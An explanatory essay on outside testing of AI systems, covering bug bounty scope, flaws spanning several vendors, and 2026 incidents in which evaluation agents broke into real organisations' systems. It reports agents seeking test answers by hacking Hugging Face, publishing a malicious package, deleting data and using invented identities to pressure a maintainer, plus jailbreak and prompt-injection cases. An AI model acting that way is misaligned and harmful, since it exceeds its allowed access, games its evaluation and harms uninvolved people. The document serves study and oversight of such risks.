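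This is a good argument against paying for every jailbreak, but not for excluding the whole category. Companies already limit the cost of security reports by requiring a working demonstration and paying only the first person to report a flaw. They can also evidently find the staff to read the kinds of reports they want, since OpenAI responded to the current wave of software flaws by paying more. In November 2026 it more than quadrupled its typical rewards for security flaws of medium severity and above, with a maximum of $172,000 including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

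Other organizations do pay for jailbreaks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). 0din, a bounty program that covers models from many developers, has a category for jailbreaks, though it excludes certain subjects for some models. Excluding jailbreaks from a public bounty therefore hasn't stopped people from looking for them or being paid for them. OpenAI and Google may not be able to do the same cheaply, however, because an open-ended offer makes costs harder to control than a fixed prize pool does.

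The argument that companies can't fix jailbreaks is weaker. A developer can't patch a model as it would patch a line of code, and retraining may stop one prompt but leave its variants working. But prompt injection has no complete fix either, and 10 of the 14 policy mentions put it in scope. Companies can also add filters around a model and improve them, which is why Anthropic paid people to attack its filters before release. An unfixable flaw may also be the kind that customers most need to hear about. A hospital that learns its chatbot will always invent some drug doses can decide not to use it for prescribing.

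Some companies rely on a definition instead. Red Hat, a software company, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for flaws that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and classes harmful output as a safety issue. The distinction helps send reports to the right people, since a security engineer can't do much about harmful output. It doesn't settle whether the company should reward someone for finding that a model discriminates.

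If the separate channels for model behavior work, the finder of a flaw excluded from a bounty loses some money, but the company still learns about the flaw. Outsiders have little way to check whether they do. The published rules of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta don't commit the companies to reporting how many complaints about model behavior they receive or what they do with them. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI credited one researcher, for a finding labeled AI safety. Microsoft may have received far more reports, because the page lists only people who worked with the company on a fix.

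Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track reports of content problems and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm, though they don't argue that vendors should pay for such reports. Tracking and data sharing would help most with flaws that show up only across many conversations. To show that a chatbot gives women worse financial advice, a researcher might need answers to 1,000 matched pairs of questions. She could attach them to an email to Anthropic or a submission to Microsoft's portal, but a feedback button under a single answer wouldn't help her, because each answer may look reasonable by itself.

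## Testing products built on another company's model

Most bug bounties cover only the systems of the company that runs them. This works for a chatbot that one company built entirely itself, but a hospital, bank or toymaker usually rents its model from an upstream provider and may buy other parts elsewhere. A flaw in such a product can be in the model, in the deployer's own software or in how the two interact.

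### Why neither company can authorize the whole test

A hospital can invite a security firm to test its website and the instructions it gives to another company's model, but the firm's prompts still run on that company's servers, where that company's usage policy applies.

The provider, by contrast, doesn't control the hospital's patient records and can't repair the hospital's code, so it has little reason to invite tests of either. Anthropic used to exclude from its disclosure policy any system "owned, operated, or controlled by any third party", even one on an Anthropic domain. The Russian technology company Yandex excludes flaws in services run by its cloud customers, according to Yandex's *AI / ML Security*. Microsoft's older bounty terms excluded flaws in applications that its users created.

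OpenAI's safety bounty covers connectors, which link its products to other companies' tools. It pays up to $7,500 for connector flaws that could cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. But OpenAI says tests of connections using the MCP standard "must comply with the terms of service of any third parties". A tester could therefore earn a reward for a flaw in the link between ChatGPT and a calendar service, but the calendar company still decides whether she may test its side of the link.

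AI companies follow the same principle when they test other companies' software. Anthropic's published principles for reporting flaws it finds in such software cover closed-source products only where Anthropic "has obtained appropriate authorization" to do the research.

Some deployers also exclude flaws in the model. Piao and colleagues quote the browser company Brave, which doesn't accept "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities. Sycamore, which runs a platform for AI agents, excludes services and dependencies it doesn't control, which would cover another company's model without naming it.

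Nobody seems to have counted how many deployers do this. Piao and colleagues sorted policies by type of flaw, not by who owned the faulty part. Their nearest category is supply chain flaws, which typically enter a product through outside components. Policies mentioned these only five times and accepted them four times, too few to establish a pattern. The study also left out companies that merely install a chatbot, which are the most likely to depend on somebody else's model.

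### A chatbot with four owners

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about appointments and test results. The hospital wrote the application, but an AI company supplies the model, a cloud company supplies a filter that checks inputs and outputs, and a records company supplies the connector that fetches patients' files.

A flaw can arise in any one of these four layers or in several at once, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations.

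| Layers involved | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | The application shows a patient's chat to the next person who uses the same computer |
| Two | 6 | The filter checks only English, but the model also answers in Polish |
| Three | 4 | The connector fetches too many files, the application passes them all on, and the model quotes the wrong one |
| Four | 1 | The same thing happens, and the filter deletes the name that would have alerted the patient to the mistake |

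Whoever owns a layer, whether the hospital or one of the companies, can authorize tests for that layer's flaws and repair them alone. This covers the four single-layer flaws. The other 11 combinations cross ownership lines and may not fit any single company's policy. A fifth owner would raise the total to 31 combinations, 26 of which cross ownership lines. Buying more parts from one supplier may help only slightly. If the AI company also supplied the filter, the number of the original 15 combinations that involve more than one owner would fall only from 11 to 10.

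These are counts of combinations, not flaws, so they don't mean that 11 out of 15 flaws cross ownership lines. Most flaws could easily sit in one layer, and some combinations may never produce a flaw.

### One flaw, from permission to repair

The three-layer flaw in the table could happen without an attacker. Suppose patients log in with a code sent to their phone. The connector looks up the phone number and returns the file of every patient registered under that number, as documented. The application passes all the files to the model and tells it to use the one that matches the patient's name. The model nearly always does, but once in 200 requests it uses the wrong file and gives a mother her adult daughter's test results. The cloud company designed its filter to catch abuse and threats, so the filter lets the answer through.

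To test for this, the hospital could create two fictitious patients who share a phone number and let an independent evaluator log in as one of them. She would need to send about 600 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Each request would pass through the model, the filter and the connector. She wouldn't need a jailbreak, but the records company's contract might forbid security tests, and the AI company might consider hundreds of scripted requests suspicious. Any penalty would probably fall on the hospital's account, and real patients would lose the chatbot. A cautious hospital could refuse the test for that reason alone.

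Suppose a patient discovers the flaw by chance and reports it. The AI company could accurately reply that the model was given files it should never have received, the cloud company that its filter worked as described, and the records company that the connector returned what the application requested. The hospital is the right place to send the report, but it may not have a channel for security reports or anyone who can diagnose the problem.

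The patient also can't supply the details that the AI company would want. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Of these details, most reporting forms collect only the model's name, which a patient using a hospital's chatbot may not know.

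The hospital can fix the flaw by passing only the right file to the model. But other hospitals may have built chatbots on the same connector. The records company could protect all of them by changing the connector to return one file at a time, but it has little reason to do so unless somebody tells it what happened.

A single researcher's account, in Bugcrowd's *URGENT*, illustrates how hard it can be to find the source of this kind of leak. The researcher received a response with detailed information that hadn't come from their own account or uploads. The vendor's bounty program classified the report as critical and paid $2,000. The researcher wrote that the cause could have been the shared servers that ran the model or the system that retrieved documents. A language model can also invent a convincing patient, so only someone with access to the real records can tell whether an answer exposed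 a real person's information.

### Disputes and shared flaws in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of several AI toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy that first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear discussed sex in detail and explained where to find knives, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. OpenAI treated this as the toymaker's fault. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

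FoloToy withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale. According to AFP, the company's website said the toy now used a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, but Futurism found that customers could choose two newer OpenAI models. PIRG didn't need an invitation to test the bear, because its researchers could talk to it as a child would. Dealing with the problem afterward was harder, because OpenAI could cut off the toymaker's access to its models but couldn't change the toy, and the toymaker could switch models without showing whether the model or FoloToy's instructions had caused the problem.

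In 2026, the security company OX reported that a default setting in MCP, which Anthropic created, could let attackers run commands on the machines of people who had built tools with it. The article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes the disagreement that followed. Anthropic considered the behavior a feature and left developers to check what they passed to it. OX replied that it was unrealistic to expect 200,000 developers to do this correctly. Even if 99% did, 2,000 would still be exposed.

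Anthropic's strongest technical argument was that a check inside MCP would either break the connection or move the problem one layer down. The article calls both sides' positions technically coherent. The two sides also disagree about who should do the work, which a bounty can't settle. Researchers had already found and reported the problem, but it still had to be fixed.

Sometimes the same flaw affects many companies. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025). Each worked with almost identical wording on different chatbots. CERT/CC listed eight services affected by the first and seven by the second.

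CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published its notice on April 25. The notice says that various companies had responded and changed their services, but only DeepSeek has a statement in its vendor list. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture, and the list marks it as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak even though the notice names it among the affected services. Microsoft isn't on the list, although its Copilot was affected. Either CERT/CC didn't notify Microsoft separately or the list is incomplete.

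Bounties can also hide flaws that companies share. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid for reports of prompt injection flaws in their AI agents, then kept quiet about the flaws. The article traces the attacks to a general weakness of language models, which can't reliably separate data from instructions. Each company's reporting channel worked for its own product, but a smaller company that had built a similar agent would have learned little from the payments.

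### Telling every company involved

The jailbreaks in the CERT/CC notice involved the same flaw in several companies' systems. Each company could reproduce the flaw in its own system without the others' help, so separate reports are suitable in this situation. Under its former policy, Anthropic asked researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to send "separate reports to each affected organization".

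Separate reports work less well for the hospital's leak because no single company has all the parts that cause it. The AI company can't reproduce the leak without the connector, nor can the records company without the model, so four people could each read an accurate report and close it.

Confidentiality rules can make it harder to bring those people together. Under its current bounty, Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws in other organizations' services and promises never to restrict such reports. But it asks them not to give third parties any details of a flaw in its own systems without its written permission. If the flaw lies partly in Anthropic's software and partly in the hospital's, it isn't clear which rule applies to a researcher who wants to warn the hospital. Anthropic sometimes coordinates repairs by other companies and may pay $100 for a report that leads to one.

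Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the four forms run by AI developers each accepted reports only about that developer's systems. The other eight, run by coordinators such as CERT/CC and by incident databases, accepted reports about any system. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Several researchers had asked Longpre's team where to report a flaw that involved more than one developer. The answer was often to fill in several forms, which had between seven and 53 fields.

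FLARE-AI also introduces a tool of the same name, meant to reduce this work. A researcher answers as few as six required questions and can send the resulting report to many developers, coordinators and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but the paper doesn't yet measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also leaves for later work the flaws that spread because a product depends on another company's model, so the tool currently suits copied flaws better than the hospital's.

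A coordinator can help with the rest, because it can bring several companies into the same conversation. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally reports flaws in other companies' software through those companies' channels, but it may in some circumstances inform a coordinator or government agency without the company's consent. An independent evaluator who gets four refusals can also take her report to a coordinator, if she knows one exists. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of coordinators than software security experts were.

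### Bounties that cross company lines

In December 2025 Microsoft extended its bounty to code it doesn't own. According to Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), a critical flaw in third-party or open-source code can earn a reward if it directly affects Microsoft's online services and no other bounty covers it. Microsoft promises to do "whatever it takes" to get the flaw repaired, whoever owns the code. It explains that flaws often emerge "at the seams where components interact".

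Microsoft's wider rules led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards that wouldn't previously have qualified, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, the company paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026. The newly eligible flaws therefore accounted for about 4% of that total, in roughly half a year. The figures don't separate third-party code from the Microsoft websites and cloud services that became eligible at the same time, and they don't show how many of the flaws involved AI.

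Still, the extension shows that a company can accept responsibility for a flaw in somebody else's code when it harms the company's own service. If the hospital adopted the same rule, it would have to accept the report about the mother and daughter without first deciding which layer caused the leak. Microsoft's own bounty wouldn't cover that leak, even if Microsoft supplied the filter, because the flaw affects the hospital's service, not Microsoft's.

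Mozilla's 0DIN program pays up to $15,000 for flaws in other companies' models and applications. In 2026, its *Program Scope* listed 41 models by name, from 14 developers, plus a category for others.

The program covers applications less fully. 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed eight separately, including the coding tool Cursor and Perplexity's Comet browser, but none from health care. The terms allow other applications if they are commonly used, but one hospital's chatbot probably wouldn't qualify. The hospital's leak would also be ineligible because 0DIN requires an application flaw to begin with a prompt injection, and the mother only asked for her results.

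Mozilla can pay a researcher for reporting a flaw in Claude or Copilot, but it can't authorize anyone to look for one, and its terms contain no promise of legal protection. The terms also require a researcher who accepts payment to keep the details confidential until the agreed publication date, which could stop her from warning other affected companies herself.

0DIN tries to contact the company responsible and offer it the full report. For an application flaw, it gives the company up to 120 days to fix it before publishing, or publishes within 30 days if it can't reach the company. For a model flaw, it sets no deadline and waits to publish until it decides that the flaw no longer matters much in mainstream models.

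### Testing a copy

A researcher can avoid much of the permission problem by testing her own copy of a product's parts, such as a model with published weights. The *Participation Guidelines* of the bounty platform huntr require researchers to demonstrate flaws on a copy they run themselves. The platform typically rejects flaws in live systems and demonstrations on a copy that another company hosts.

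An evaluator can also pay for direct access to a closed model and build an imitation of the product. Futurism describes how PIRG did this in a 2026 follow-up to its toy tests. When PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, while Anthropic asked how it planned to use the models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Tests like this must still follow the model provider's terms, but they don't need the toymaker's permission.

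These routes considerably weaken the claim that nobody can examine a model inside another company's product. If the model sometimes confuses two patients with the same surname, a researcher can find this out by testing with invented patient files, then report the flaw to the model's developer or possibly sell the finding to Mozilla.

By testing an imitation, a researcher can learn that a type of flaw is possible, but not whether a particular hospital's chatbot has it. She would have to guess the hospital's instructions to the model, its filter settings and how its connector handles shared phone numbers. If she wrongly guessed that the connector returns one file at a time, her copy would not leak even though the real chatbot does.

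Uninvited evaluators are most likely to miss flaws that depend on such private details. The hospital can largely fix this by setting up fictitious patients and getting its three suppliers to agree to the test in writing, ideally when it signs their contracts. Evaluators had usually managed to test for the other flaws in this section, but then had trouble finding someone who would accept the report and repair the flaw.

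## Testing live systems

Even after the hospital's suppliers agree to a test, the hospital has to choose whether to give the evaluator access to the chatbot patients use or to a copy. A copy is safer, because a mistake can't send a real patient the wrong results. But the copy may stop matching the real chatbot as soon as someone changes an instruction or the AI company updates the model.

### What a copy leaves out

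| What the live system has | Flaw that a copy could miss | Common obstacle to testing it live |
|---|---|---|
| Current instructions and filters | A new instruction that makes the model abusive | Bans on bypassing safeguards |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Planted text that corrupts later answers | Bans on affecting other users |
| Connected tools | An email or payment that should never have gone out | The tool owner's consent |
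| Other people's data | One customer's file in another's answer | Bans on touching other accounts |
| Real traffic | Errors that appear only when servers are busy | Bans on disruption and heavy traffic |
| Unannounced updates | A fault that lasts a few hours | Limits on automated queries |

The hospital can easily copy its own instructions and filters into a test system. Simulating several thousand patients on a Monday morning would be much harder, and copying real patients' files would create a new privacy risk.

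As is typical, Microsoft's rules for testing its cloud services prohibit attempts to knock a service offline, automated tests that generate a lot of traffic, and access to any data that isn't the tester's own. A tester may create a few accounts and attack one from another. These rules are sensible, since testing shouldn't cut customers off from a service. But an outsider who follows them can't find a fault that appears only under heavy load, so the company has to look for such faults itself.

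### Failures outside the model

xAI's chatbot Grok failed publicly twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. In May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the instructions for the version of Grok that answers posts on X. In July, the same bot praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had given it outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and said the underlying model wasn't the cause.

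The July update to Grok was live for 16 hours. A researcher who queried the model through xAI's API that day would probably have missed the problem, as would someone who had tested the bot on X a week earlier. After the May failure, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. This helps outsiders build a closer copy of the bot, but it didn't prevent the July failure.

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks, although Anthropic hadn't meant to change the model. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, which offered the same model. Two evaluators could therefore have tested Sonnet 4 on the same day and reached different conclusions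 because they had bought access from different companies.

If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, a tester would need to send about 370 separate requests for a 95% chance of reaching one at least once. She would then have to recognize that an ordinary-looking answer was worse than it should have been. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

Direct comparisons of a model with the product built on it seem to be rare. OpenAI made one after its models broke into another company's computers during a test in July 2026. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during a hacking exercise, with and without ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

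OpenAI had an interest in showing that its product was safer than its model, and the comparison covers only one kind of behavior. In Grok's failures, by contrast, the product behaved worse than the model. Evaluators who test only the model therefore can't assume that their results are either a worst case or a best case for the product.

### What ordinary accounts can reveal

Researchers can test some parts of a live product by signing up as customers. In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. The chatbot often gave warnings, but it also helped with drug use, extreme diets and suicide notes. When it refused, the researchers could often get it to answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. In a larger test, they judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful.

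The group had an interest in the chatbot failing, because a failure would support its campaign, and others might define "harmful" differently. Still, the group's method tested how the product treats an account that appears to belong to a child, which a test of the model alone would leave out. It also put nobody else at risk, because the researchers were talking only to the chatbot.

That changes when the system being tested is an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent can contact strangers and access their computers while its tester isn't watching.

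### The 2026 evaluation incidents

Developers and evaluators often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find hidden data. They usually switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in such exercises had acted against real targets.

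OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had reached the internet during an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and got into accounts on four other services. Cohen and colleagues put the total at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.

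After searching 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Two hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, according to Anthropic's later assessment, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

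The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

AISI's case differed because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

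All three bodies were reporting on themselves, and the first accounts weren't always reliable. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, partly because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task.

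Outside reviewers can check such claims. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own report on OpenAI's incident in August. METR has an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight-week investigation, and AISI has said it intends to work with METR too.

The companies have faced delays and investigations. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), and in late August its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later, and Delaware has since served one too (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following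 Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

### Who is responsible for an agent's break-in

An AI company's permission to test its model doesn't authorize an evaluator's agent to enter somebody else's computer. AISI had permission to test Mythos 5 with its filters off, but the agent carried out much of its activity on GitHub, which had never agreed to take part. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service.

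Several parties could be responsible for the same intrusion. In Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic supplied the model and the evaluation company Irregular built the exercise. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In AISI's case, the government institute chose the task and opened the connection, and two companies supplied the models.

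Experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* considered the company that created the agent the most obvious target for a civil lawsuit. That company is also likely to have the most money. But the Perplexity ruling treated the agent's user as the one gaining access, which could make the evaluator a target. Cooley explains that the judges also thought Amazon was unlikely to win under California's computer access law.

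Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the outside server. An evaluator often provides both the task and the machine that the agent runs on, so she would have trouble arguing that someone else gained the access. But Perplexity's shoppers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, whereas no evaluator in these incidents says she wanted her agent to visit a stranger's server.

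The intent requirement is the evaluator's best protection under the CFAA. Her agent may have done things that would clearly be illegal for a human hacker, as Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says of the actions OpenAI described. But prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the access, and the courts haven't settled how that requirement applies to agents.

Cohen and colleagues think the offense of recklessly causing damage offers a way around this. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside world. But the offense still requires intentional access, even if the damage is only reckless.

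The two precedents they cite don't remove the difficulty. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. But Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic say they didn't mean their models to reach outside systems.

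How much protection the evaluator gets probably depends on what she knew and when. Suppose a university lab runs a hacking exercise overnight.

- If the lab checked that the exercise was sealed off and the agent got out through an unknown flaw, a criminal case would be weak.
- If the lab left the internet open so that the agent could download tools, it still didn't intend a break-in. But after the disclosures of 2026 it would find it hard to say that nobody could have foreseen one.
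- If a researcher sees at 2 a.m. that the agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue because the results are interesting, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the access had become intentional.

The last case matters more now that evaluators are starting to monitor agents in real time. Monitoring lets them stop an intrusion sooner, but it also creates a record of what they knew. A lab that sets up alerts needs someone with the authority to end the run when one goes off. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

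Cohen and colleagues advise companies to make a record before reducing any safeguards, covering their risk assessment, their containment measures and who approved them. Such a record could help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it could also hurt an evaluator who wrote down a risk and then did nothing about it.

A lack of intent offers less protection outside the CFAA. A victim could sue for negligence, which generally depends on whether the evaluator took reasonable care. The state investigations of OpenAI focus on its oversight and safeguards, and could be expensive even if they end without a penalty. OpenAI can afford that expense, but a similar investigation might force a nonprofit with a dozen employees to close.

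In Britain, the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act also requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap here and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause this sort of harm. Such an offense could apply to evaluators as well as developers, depending on what counts as a release.

So far, the victims' attitude has probably mattered as much as the law. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation and publicly thanked it, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help it defend itself. An academic whose agent broke into a bank's systems would have much less to offer the bank.

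### Testing without the internet

AISI used to allow internet access by default in this kind of cyber test, but now requires staff to justify it each time. OpenAI has since added controls to isolate its riskier work from the internet.

Anthropic also paused external hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents and has resumed them under new practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By default, their exercises should have no connection except to the model. If evaluators need internet access, Anthropic will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task. The practices don't apply to people who test Anthropic's released models with the normal safeguards on.

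Anthropic also wants evaluators to check in advance that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. OpenAI's incident supports this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other while looking for a way around them. But a task that no model has solved may still be solvable, and an evaluator who drops all such tasks can't find out when a new model can solve them.

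The offline rule has a larger drawback. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. A sealed test with no people in it would also have missed the agent's attempt to deceive strangers. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and AISI had never before seen an agent attempt this kind of deception against real people.

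An evaluator can add simulated people and websites, but must then work out whether the agent believes they are real. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might refuse to do the same to a real company, or they might persuade themselves to do it, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Its pre-release testing had also not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

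Anthropic could study this question in such detail only because it had transcripts from the real incidents. No responsible evaluator would deliberately cause more incidents, since the people affected wouldn't have agreed to take part. The new restrictions are therefore justified, even though they leave evaluators knowing less about how an agent treats strangers when it has good evidence that they are real.

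Evaluators can recover some of that knowledge with partial access. AISI is building finer controls into its exercises, which could, for example, let an agent download software from an approved list but not send messages. This would restore some of the tools a human attacker has, but not the human targets. To provide those targets, a company such as GitHub could set up a closed section of its real website, where staff who had agreed to take part would play the maintainers of invented projects. The staff would have to keep this up for days, however, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and an evaluator might need hundreds of runs to measure something that happens in a few percent of them.

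## What invited evaluators can see and publish

A company that invites evaluators can show them things no customer sees, such as unreleased models, training records and the software that monitors its own AI agents. In return, the evaluators accept conditions on what they examine and what they tell the public. Between 2025 and late 2026, evaluators won better terms at a few large companies, though the companies still decide whom to invite.

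### From written approval to redaction

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish noncommercial research only with OpenAI's written approval. Their work product was confidential, as were the terms of the agreement and any output from an unreleased model. If OpenAI never released the model, they would need written permission to quote its output. In another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations ended after two years, by which time few people would still be using the model.

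OpenAI let evaluators publish, and said it reviewed drafts to protect confidential information and check facts. Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions.

METR got looser terms for a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of such information. The four companies named are therefore those that stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether others were invited or withdrew.

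### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but can't veto METR's reports. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

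OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed in November as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the four chosen evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

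| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use of models, with a team of six for four months | OpenAI must confirm facts learned only from talking to staff |
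| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

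Transluce can likewise ask for more access during its six weeks and report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee will therefore learn about problems in internal-only models that Transluce can't make public, but outsiders will have to trust it to act on them.

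OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but they give OpenAI a way to keep out someone it finds difficult.

Money seems to be a smaller problem than selection. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment for a long assessment at Anthropic, apart from free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the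 company for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its work looks much like contracting for OpenAI.

### Findings that needed an invitation

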